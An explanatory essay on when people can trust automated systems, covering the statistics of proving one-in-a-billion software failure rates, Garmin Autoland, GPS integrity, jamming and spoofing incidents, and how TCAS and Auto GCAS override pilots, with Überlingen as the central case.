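If all of the 100 or so test landings of an automatic landing system succeed, that result supports only the claim that fewer than about 3% of landings would fail. A system that crashed on one landing in 50 would still have a 13% chance of passing such a test.

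For failure rates per hour, n is the number of hours flown. Boeing estimates that the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, so the FAA's limits for serious failure conditions translate into flying time as follows:

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Clean hours needed | Time for the present jet fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About a day and a half |
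| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Under five months |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 38 years |

Commercial jets have flown about two billion hours since 1959. Even if all those jets had carried the same system and it had never failed, the record would be too short to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A single aircraft type has flown far fewer hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying the present average of about 2,550 hours a year, would need almost 1,200 years to fly enough hours.

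Those totals also hold only if nothing fails and the software doesn't change. One failure would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Strictly, engineers should also restart the count whenever they change the software, because a correction can introduce a new fault. For the MAX, even a million hours without a failure would have supported only a rate below three failures per million hours, which is 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

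### Testing software to one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could get around these numbers for software. In the first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so a laboratory testing one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and the budget rarely allows more than ten because such systems are expensive.

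One shortcut might be to fix errors as testing reveals them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs from a program had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the improvement continued at the same pace, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

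Running the tests faster than real time helps only when a program rarely receives inputs. If it receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing may be enough. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more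 often than independence would predict. Those programs were fairly unreliable, so the result may not hold for very reliable ones. But to show that very reliable versions fail independently, researchers would have to watch for joint failures for as long as it would take to test the whole system.

The second paper approached the problem through degrees of belief. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is

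t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. It would have to run for a billion hours without failure before an observer could give it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Someone who claims more after a short test must have believed most of the claim before the test, and needs good grounds for that belief.

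Littlewood and Strigini looked for such grounds. A developer's past success adds only modest confidence. If a method has produced n products and all of them met the target, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. Ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Mathematical proofs can rule out certain errors, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

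They did not conclude that the target was absurd. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years for any one critical system, and an aircraft has many. But a sensible requirement can still be impossible to verify before people start to rely on the system.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still considered their basic message valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software. A nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code can support stronger claims than a large air traffic control network.

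Specialists still disagree about whether engineers should express their doubts about software as probabilities. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor criticised attempts to put failure rates on software, and quoted a standard that gives no guidance on certain prediction methods because their results do not deserve confidence. Littlewood and Strigini defended the use of probability in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Work on the mathematics continues, for instance in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). Neither side has offered a practical test that could establish, before complex flight software enters service, that it will fail no more than once in a billion hours.

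### Garmin's emergency autoland

Garmin Autoland's sales suggest that an operating record is not the main reason people trust a machine. The system takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, contacts air traffic control and lands the aircraft. It was first certified in May 2020. By October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), but it had only one recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

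Even that case was not the emergency Garmin had designed Autoland for, in which the pilot is incapacitated. On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started automatically, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. But both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. The operator told reporters that the pilots had deliberately left Autoland engaged, and called this "conservative judgment", as Ryan reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

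The approved flight manual limits the system to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that Garmin had certified it to a lower reliability standard than an airliner's autoland. Garmin argued that meeting the one-in-a-billion standard would make the system too expensive for most small aircraft, and that an aircraft without a working pilot has little chance of landing safely anyway. The FAA and its European counterpart broadly agreed. The system cannot abandon a landing and try again. The King Air's pilots also found that they could use only the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled the system. The FAA opened an investigation into the flight, and Garmin began to reconsider some of its assumptions about how conscious pilots might use the system.

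Some invented figures show why the lower standard can be reasonable. Suppose passengers without a pilot have a 5% chance of surviving, and an emergency system lands safely nine times out of ten. Those passengers would be far better off with the system. But an airline that used it for 1,000 landings a day would crash about 100 aircraft daily. The King Air's pilots were somewhere between these cases, since they could still fly but had an emergency to manage.

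The single success provides almost no evidence about Autoland's reliability. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for one trial, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Garmin's evidence comes from flight tests that began in 2014 and from its analysis of how the system could fail. Buyers and regulators have accepted that evidence with almost no operating record, largely because the alternative is an aircraft that nobody on board can land.

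## How does satellite navigation earn trust, and what happens when its signal is false?

An airport can keep vehicles away from the transmitters that guide an automatic landing. Satellite navigation serves billions of receivers from transmitters about 20,000 kilometres away, and nobody can check the position each receiver calculates. Aviation trusts it largely because engineers have added systems that warn the crew within seconds when a position may be wrong. These warnings, which drivers don't have, work well when a satellite develops a fault but much less well when somebody on the ground transmits a false signal.

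### Four distances and a clock

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The signal from a satellite directly overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive, according to *GPS Operation*, lecture slides from MSOE, an American engineering school.

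One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Two spheres meet in a circle and three meet at two points, one of which is usually far out in space. Three satellites would therefore be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, but it has a cheap one, and light travels a long way in a millionth of a second:

299,792,458 m/s × 0.000001 s ≈ 300 m

If the receiver's clock is a millionth of a second fast, every satellite seems 300 metres too far away. Because this error is the same for all of them, the receiver can treat it as one more unknown. For a satellite at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance pᵢ is

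pᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

where x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. Four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns. The receiver in effect adjusts its clock until all four spheres meet at one point. This also gives it very accurate time, which is why telephone networks and power grids use GPS as a clock. An error in a satellite's own clock is more troublesome, because it changes only one of the distances and the receiver cannot solve for it in the same way.

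Earlier methods were much less precise than satellite navigation. Airliners crossing an ocean used to carry a navigator, who measured the height of stars with a sextant and, between sightings, estimated the position from heading, speed and wind. The estimate could be ten miles off. Over land, pilots followed radio beacons. VOR beacons give the aircraft's direction from the beacon, and DME beacons give its distance. A one-degree error in direction puts an aircraft a mile off course at 60 miles from the beacon.

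Inertial systems, not GPS, replaced most airline navigators, starting around 1970. These systems track position by adding up every acceleration and turn since departure. They need no outside signal, but their position error typically grows by about a mile for each hour of flight. GPS, which became fully operational in 1995, does not drift this way.

### Accuracy and integrity

A navigation system's accuracy is how close its computed position usually is to the true one. Its integrity is how far a user can trust it to warn in time when that position is not safe to use. Suppose a receiver is within two metres of the true position on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the last day it is two kilometres off and gives no warning. It is usually very accurate, but a pilot using it to descend through cloud on that last day could fly into a hill. A receiver that is usually 20 metres off, but reliably warns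 when the error is larger, would be safer for that pilot.

The simplest protection against a faulty satellite is to use more than the four needed to compute a position. With only four, the receiver will compute a position even if one signal is wrong, because four equations in four unknowns nearly always have a solution. Suppose the receiver picks up five satellites, and a fault makes one seem 500 metres too far away. The receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and compute five positions. These will disagree, so it can warn the crew, but it cannot identify the correct one. With six satellites, it can test each group of five for agreement. Only the group without the faulty satellite will agree, so the receiver can drop that satellite and continue. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. It needs satellites spread widely across the sky, and it usually assumes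 that only one is faulty.

For landing approaches, ground monitoring gives stronger protection. The American system, WAAS, began serving aviation in 2003, and the European one, EGNOS, in 2011. Both have ground stations at precisely surveyed sites, so each station's measured distance to a satellite can be compared with the distance expected from its known position. Central computers turn the differences into corrections, estimate how large the remaining errors could be, and send both to aircraft through satellites in geostationary orbit. They can also send a signal that makes receivers stop using a particular satellite.

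The LPV-200 approach relies on such a system. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), it guides an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot needs to see the ground. That is the same height as a standard Category I instrument approach. The navigation magazine *Coordinates* gives its horizontal alert limit, and Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* gives its time to alert. The other two figures also come from the international requirements for this type of approach.

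| Requirement for LPV-200 | Limit |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 metres |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 metres |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Permitted risk of a larger error without a timely warning | 1 in 5 million approaches |

An aircraft's receiver cannot measure its position error without knowing its true position, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error is extremely unlikely to exceed. For height, this is 5.33 times the estimated standard deviation of the error. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the error exceeds this distance is about one in ten million.

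Suppose the standard deviation is 5 metres at the start of an approach. The vertical protection level is then about 27 metres, so the approach can continue because this is within the 35-metre limit. If a disturbance in the upper atmosphere raises the standard deviation to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres and the receiver withdraws the guidance. The crew must then climb away or use another type of approach they have prepared. The actual error may have been two metres throughout, but the receiver withdraws the guidance because it can no longer rule out a dangerous error.

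EGNOS takes up to 5.2 of the six seconds to detect a problem and send the warning, which leaves 0.8 seconds for the aircraft to display it. An airliner descending at 12 feet a second drops about 70 feet in those six seconds. The 35-metre limit and the height at which the crew must see the runway have to allow for this drop.

During two periods on one day in 2023, a human error caused EGNOS to declare every GPS satellite unusable, according to Hammack's *Inertial Reference Systems*, an article from the equipment maker Honeywell. As with the VC10's nuisance disconnects, pilots lost a service that was probably safe to use.

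### The failures of January 2016 and July 2019

The American military announced the official GPS performance reports for 2013 to 2015 under the title *New reports confirm near-perfect performance record for civil GPS service*. In January 2016, operators removed the oldest GPS satellite from service, and because of an error, their ground software sent wrong data to other satellites. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, reconstructs what happened next.

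GPS keeps its own time, and each satellite broadcasts a correction for converting it to civil time. For almost 14 hours, 15 satellites broadcast a correction that was wrong by about 13 microseconds, more than 300 times the 40-nanosecond limit that the published standard set for 95% of the time. This caused no navigation errors, because receivers compute positions in GPS time and use the correction only to display civil time. iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly* quoted a physicist who warned of navigation errors of nearly 3.9 kilometres, the distance light travels in 13 microseconds. Some equipment that needs exact civil time had trouble.

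Receivers could have rejected the bad data because it carried a reference date in May 2014 and at least one satellite with correct data was in view everywhere on Earth. Many receivers did reject it, but others had no check to catch it. After users reported the problem, the operators replaced the data on all 15 satellites in about an hour and a half.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, failed on July 10, 2019. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Initial Services* (2019) traces the outage to several unrelated events that put parts of the ground system out of step with each other. The satellites were healthy, but the ground system could no longer produce the messages that receivers need. Galileo's two control centres normally back each other up, but that backup was temporarily unavailable while engineers installed an upgrade meant to make the system more robust. Recovery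 took six days. De Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by 'mishandling & improper installation of equipment'* reports that an independent inquiry blamed equipment that staff had mishandled and installed badly. Receivers that could also use GPS kept working, as AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019) reported, but those that depended on Galileo alone could not compute a position.

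Galileo reported that its service was degraded from 1:00 a.m. on July 11, and told users to stop using its signals from 1:50 a.m. the next day. Its rules allowed up to 72 hours for such a notice in an unplanned event. The limit for warning pilots on an LPV-200 approach is six seconds, but Galileo was not offering a monitored landing service. Such a system can give accurate positions on nearly every day of the year without guaranteeing a quick warning when something goes wrong.

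Both failures could also occur without breaching official performance standards. Kovach and colleagues calculated that the wrong GPS correction would have had to last 36 hours in a 30-day period to break the accuracy standard. *The July Galileo Outage* points out that Galileo could be out for 6.9 days in any 30 and still meet its minimum performance levels.

### Jamming and spoofing

GPS signals are so weak when they reach the ground, at around a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, that a modest transmitter can drown them out. This is called jamming. Spoofing is harder because the transmitter has to imitate the satellites so that a receiver computes a false position or time. A crew usually notices jamming at once because the position disappears, but a spoofed receiver can keep showing a position that looks normal.

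Spoofing gets around both kinds of integrity monitoring. RAIM checks for one satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the others, but a competent spoofer makes all the false signals consistent. A landing system's safety analysis would call the false transmitter a common cause, because it produces all the false signals at once. WAAS and EGNOS check the real satellites from their own ground stations, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the spoofer and receive nothing unusual.

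Interference has become routine in some regions. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft record automatically, so it does not depend on pilots choosing to report. Aircraft lost GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021. The rate rose to 56.1 in 2024, then only slightly to 57.1 in 2025, or about one loss for every 18 flights. Late data may raise the 2025 figure.

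Those figures do not count spoofing separately. Spoofing incidents almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, rising 193%, according to IATA's annual safety report as covered in Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Such counts are less certain because they depend on who detects and reports an event. Pilots reported only 2.6% to 8.1% of the interference that monitoring equipment detected each month from December 2025 to May 2026, according to slides from a workshop held by ICAO (2026).

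Armed forces are the largest source of interference, according to IATA. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* explains that the false signals that reach airliners are largely meant to mislead military aircraft and drones. The effects extend well beyond war zones. On November 9, 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

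### An approach to Bacău

On December 2, 2025, an Airbus A319 of the Romanian airline Dan Air was descending towards Bacău, in eastern Romania, where the crew planned to land on runway 34 using the instrument landing system. *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a preliminary notice from France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, lists what happened in the cockpit.

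Fault messages appeared several times for both GPS receivers, but the navigation computer still showed "HIGH ACCURACY", which Airbus uses when the estimated position error is within the required limit. The aircraft then ended up about four nautical miles right of the runway's extended centre line. The terrain warning sounded while the crew were trying to get back to the landing system's beams.

That warning was hard to interpret because the system behind it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can set it off when there is no danger or keep it silent when there is. The crew treated it as real, climbed to about 11,000 feet and asked the controller for headings. The controller used radar to guide them back to the centre line. The regional newspaper Deșteptarea reported that they landed on runway 34 about 25 minutes later and that Dan Air's own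 investigation pointed to spoofing. Romania's accident investigators opened a separate inquiry.

One false GPS signal can produce a string of apparently unrelated faults. Besides the map, GPS feeds the aircraft's clock, its weather radar, its text link with controllers and the position it broadcasts to other aircraft, according to *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), a report by OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators and crews. In late 2023, an A380 was cruising at 38,000 feet over Egypt when its map put it near Beirut airport at 2,000 feet and a voice warning told the crew to pull up, according to Times Aerospace's *Deliberate GPS interference*. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. *Effects of manipulated GNSS* (2025), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warns that some effects may even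 last into the aircraft's next flight.

The longer-term danger is that pilots learn to ignore the terrain warning, which has prevented many crashes. The federation's president, Ron Hay, told ABC17 News that some of his colleagues regularly get false warnings and that "It's becoming normalized." At Bacău, a crew used to false alarms might have continued the approach. That could have been fatal, since the preliminary notice lists "proximity to ground" among the features of the event.

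### What crews fall back on

An airliner that loses GPS can still fly normally and has other ways to navigate. Its inertial system provides a position immediately. That position drifts by about a mile an hour, so it is accurate enough for some time in cruise but not for a landing. On some aircraft, the navigation computer also calculates a position from the distances to two or more DME beacons. Near the airport, the crew can use the instrument landing system, which does not need satellites. Controllers can also see the aircraft on radar and give the crew headings to fly.

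Many modern aircraft use GPS to correct the drift of the inertial system, so a spoofed signal can corrupt that fallback too. Beacons are vulnerable because they cost money to maintain and seem unnecessary as long as GPS works. *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a 2026 presentation by Careen, the head of operations and safety at IATA, urged governments to keep VOR, DME and instrument landing systems until there are robust alternatives. In July, EASA (2026) recommended standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference, new training, and measures to ensure that controllers have enough capacity. Controllers need that capacity because an aircraft that navigates for itself needs little attention, but if a dozen lose GPS together, one controller may have to guide them all at once.

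An accident in New Mexico shows how quickly that work can build up. Shortly before midnight on May 13, 2026, a twin-engine Beech C90 left Roswell to collect a patient from Ruidoso. The military was jamming GPS in the area and had published a warning about it. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the first findings of the American accident investigators.

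At midnight the controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet too high. The crew replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller gave them one, and they asked for the ground-based landing system instead of the satellite approach they had first requested. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one needed extra help to find a ground beacon. Meanwhile, the controller and a supervisor worked to have the jamming stopped, and by 12:07 the aircraft's tracking data had returned to normal.

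A minute later the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them to approach by sight. The supervisor then told the military it could resume jamming. The night was moonless, and mountains more than 10,000 feet high lay between the aircraft and the airport. The aircraft hit the mountains at about 9,950 feet, killing all four people on board.

Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash, and the crew had chosen to fly by sight before they hit the mountain. Experts told the Associated Press that the pilots should have been able to land safely with ground-based aids or by looking outside (Funk, 2026, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*). The jamming may therefore have contributed little. Even so, every fallback the crew used required more of them than following a satellite route would have.

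### A correct position on a wrong map

A car's navigation unit or a phone usually computes its position by the same method, and often corrects it with motion sensors or nearby Wi-Fi networks. But no regulator sets an alert limit, a time to alert or a permitted risk for the directions it gives a driver. Even if the position were guaranteed, the directions could still be wrong because of errors in the map.

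The software treats the map as a network of junctions joined by roads, gives each road an expected travel time, and looks for the route with the lowest total. Suppose the route over a river bridge takes 10 minutes and the detour takes 18. If the bridge has collapsed but is still on the map, the software will choose the route over it, even when the satellites, the receiver and the search all work correctly.

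On the night of September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home in Hickory, North Carolina, when his car went off a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013, and he drowned. His family sued Google, saying that he had been following Google Maps and that local people had told the company about the bridge years earlier. In November 2024, three men died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car fell from an unfinished bridge, reportedly while they were following a navigation app. In both cases, the people responsible for the road had also failed to block it.

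*Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin and colleagues, 2017) draws on news reports of 158 serious incidents involving navigation devices. Missing information about the road, such as its surface or a height limit, contributed to more than 24% of them, which makes the map a frequent weak point. The reports cannot show how often such incidents happen, because newspapers are more likely to report unusual accidents and nobody counts the journeys that navigation devices made safer. Some drivers in such cases also kept going when they could see the road getting worse, an example of automation bias.

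Drivers have to find their own way when the device gives a wrong route, so it matters whether using it weakens their sense of direction. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk through a Japanese city using a GPS device, a paper map or their memory of being shown the route. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also drew less accurate sketch maps afterwards than the people who had been shown the route. The devices of the time had small screens, so part of the difference may come from poor design.

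Javadi and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 24 volunteers as they found their way through a simulation of London's Soho. When people chose their own route, activity in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, rose as they entered streets with more onward connections, but it did not when they followed instructions. This suggests that people plan less when they follow a device, but it does not show any lasting harm.

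The best-known evidence of a lasting effect comes from Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), who tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Drivers with more lifetime GPS use had poorer spatial memory when navigating unaided. They did not rate their sense of direction as worse, which makes it less likely that they used GPS more because they were already poor navigators. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. Thirteen people are too few to establish that GPS use caused the decline, and they were not randomly assigned to use GPS or go without it.

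## When is the machine allowed to overrule a person?

A pilot can normally disconnect the autopilot at any moment, and a driver can ignore the navigation unit. In a few situations in aviation, the machine takes priority. Pilots must obey an instruction from the collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. Some fighter jets take control from the pilot when the plane is about to hit the ground, and the flight control system of an Airbus in normal operation prevents a stall however hard the pilot pulls back.

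### How two aircraft agree

Controllers keep airliners apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, is the backup. About once a second it sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the change in distance between replies gives the closing speed. The computer then estimates how long remains until the two are closest:

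time = distance / closing speed

Two jets that are six nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 36 seconds before they meet. TCAS relies mainly on time rather than distance because six miles is plenty for aircraft on nearly parallel courses but very little for aircraft meeting head-on.

At cruising height, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. If the two are still on course to pass too close about 35 seconds before that point, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". It never advises a turn, because its antenna measures direction too roughly.

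The advisory would be useless if both aircraft climbed. Each computer works out whether climbing or descending would leave more height between them, and radios its choice to the other aircraft, which must then go the opposite way. If both computers pick the same direction at the same instant, the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number reverses its choice. That tie-break is arbitrary, but nobody on board has a reason to object, because either crew would accept going up or down as long as the other did the opposite.

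### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

A Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Russian Tupolev Tu-154M with 60 passengers and nine crew was flying west towards Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance on a dark, clear night. One controller in Zurich was handling both while a colleague rested, and he did not notice in time that their paths crossed. At their planned speeds, the aircraft were closing at about 660 knots.

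The timings below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the findings of Germany's accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises "descend" | TCAS advises "climb" as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | Pilot switches off the autopilot and descends | |
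| 33 | | Copilot points out the advisory; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's pilot hesitated. Six seconds after the advisory to climb, he pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller could not see TCAS advisories on his screen, so he did not know he was contradicting one. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

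The collision happened 1,110 feet below the height at which both aircraft had been cruising. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath them. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed TCAS, it would have passed above. Either the controller or TCAS could have separated the aircraft, but they collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The case for ranking TCAS above the controller is that both crews have to follow the same source, and TCAS reaches both cockpits within a second or so with compatible instructions. This holds even if TCAS is not the better judge every time.

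The rules had not settled whether crews should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The BFU found that the instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual treated controllers' instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Such a conflict had already led to a near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The last-moment dive injured about 100 people.

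### The rule, and what pilots do

After Überlingen, ICAO made explicit that a crew must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre against it. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, tells pilots to comply immediately. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. According to OPSGROUP's summary, the exception to following an advisory is a more serious danger, such as terrain or a stall. Engineers also changed the software so that it reverses its advice more readily when one aircraft is moving the wrong way.

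Pilots follow the rule much less often than its wording suggests. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar recordings from nine million flight hours over Europe to check how crews responded to advisories. They classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases the crew either did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way, and IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, puts the share that flew the opposite way at 34%. Many crews were just late, and the figures were markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but even then crews were flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

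EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of advisories, a lower rate than the radar study found. The radar study is better evidence of how often this happens, since it does not depend on memory or candour, but the survey helps to explain why. The most common reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Seeing it is a poor reason at night or at high speed. The Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing, and about half a minute before the collision their navigator said it would pass beneath them.

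The danger this causes is harder to estimate. FlightGlobal reports that vertical separation shrank substantially in a number of cases where crews responded wrongly, but there were too few cases to draw statistically significant conclusions. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service, or set to warn of traffic without giving instructions.

One response is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers this partly because it was concerned that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50 Sky Shades, an aviation news site. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot, but otherwise the aircraft follows the advisory without any action from them.

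### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet in the last moments before it would hit the ground. Fighter pilots sometimes pass out because hard turns drain blood from the brain, and a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. They can also lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures in which flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014.

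The system's monitor continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground height. If it predicts an imminent collision, a controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. The pilot regains control once the path is clear of the ground, and can also override the manoeuvre while it is happening.

A rough calculation shows how late the system can wait. An aircraft flying at v metres per second and pulling n times the force of gravity follows a curve with a radius of about

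r = v² / (g × (n − 1))

An aircraft pulling up at 250 metres per second and 5 g follows an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres. Pulling out of a 30-degree dive therefore takes r × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres of height, which the aircraft would lose in 1.7 seconds on its original path. The system needs some margin for rolling the wings level and for errors in the map, but it can still wait to take over until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already.

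The designers wait that long on purpose. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the documentation of an effort to build open-source versions, ranks the requirements:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its sensors, it switches itself off, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. If no collision is imminent, it does nothing.
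3. Avoid ground collisions.

The system's purpose is ranked last because fighter pilots dive at the ground and fly low as part of their work. If the system kept interrupting them, they would turn it off and lose its protection. The designers accept that it will sometimes fail to act when it should have, so that it very rarely acts when it should not.

Lockheed says the ground collision avoidance system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed's Israeli division gave the same figures on December 2, 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Navy is also about to install it on two aircraft types, according to Aviation Week.

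Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed counts only one. In the clearest case, in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled past vertical and was diving at about 600 miles an hour when the system took over. The aircraft was 2,600 feet above the ground when it recovered. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot pulled up.

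The evidence from before the system entered service was respectable but limited. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560. A failure rate that high would be unacceptable for an airliner's autoland, but Auto GCAS acts only when the aircraft would very probably crash otherwise. An unnecessary pull-up is the greater danger, which is another reason for the order of the priorities.

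Light aircraft have the same kind of accident but cannot climb as steeply as a fighter, so their versions of the system also have to consider climbing turns to the left and right. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) sets out how the FAA could certify one. An experimental system produced few nuisance activations in test flying, which is encouraging, but the 61 hours flown are far too few to measure rare faults.

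### Hard limits and soft limits

Auto GCAS intervenes for a few seconds in an emergency, whereas Airbus's flight envelope protection works throughout a normal flight. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, pilots of new Airbus designs have steered with a sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent an A320 from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g, or raising its nose far enough to stall the wings. If a pilot holds the stick fully back, the aircraft pulls up as hard as it safely can.

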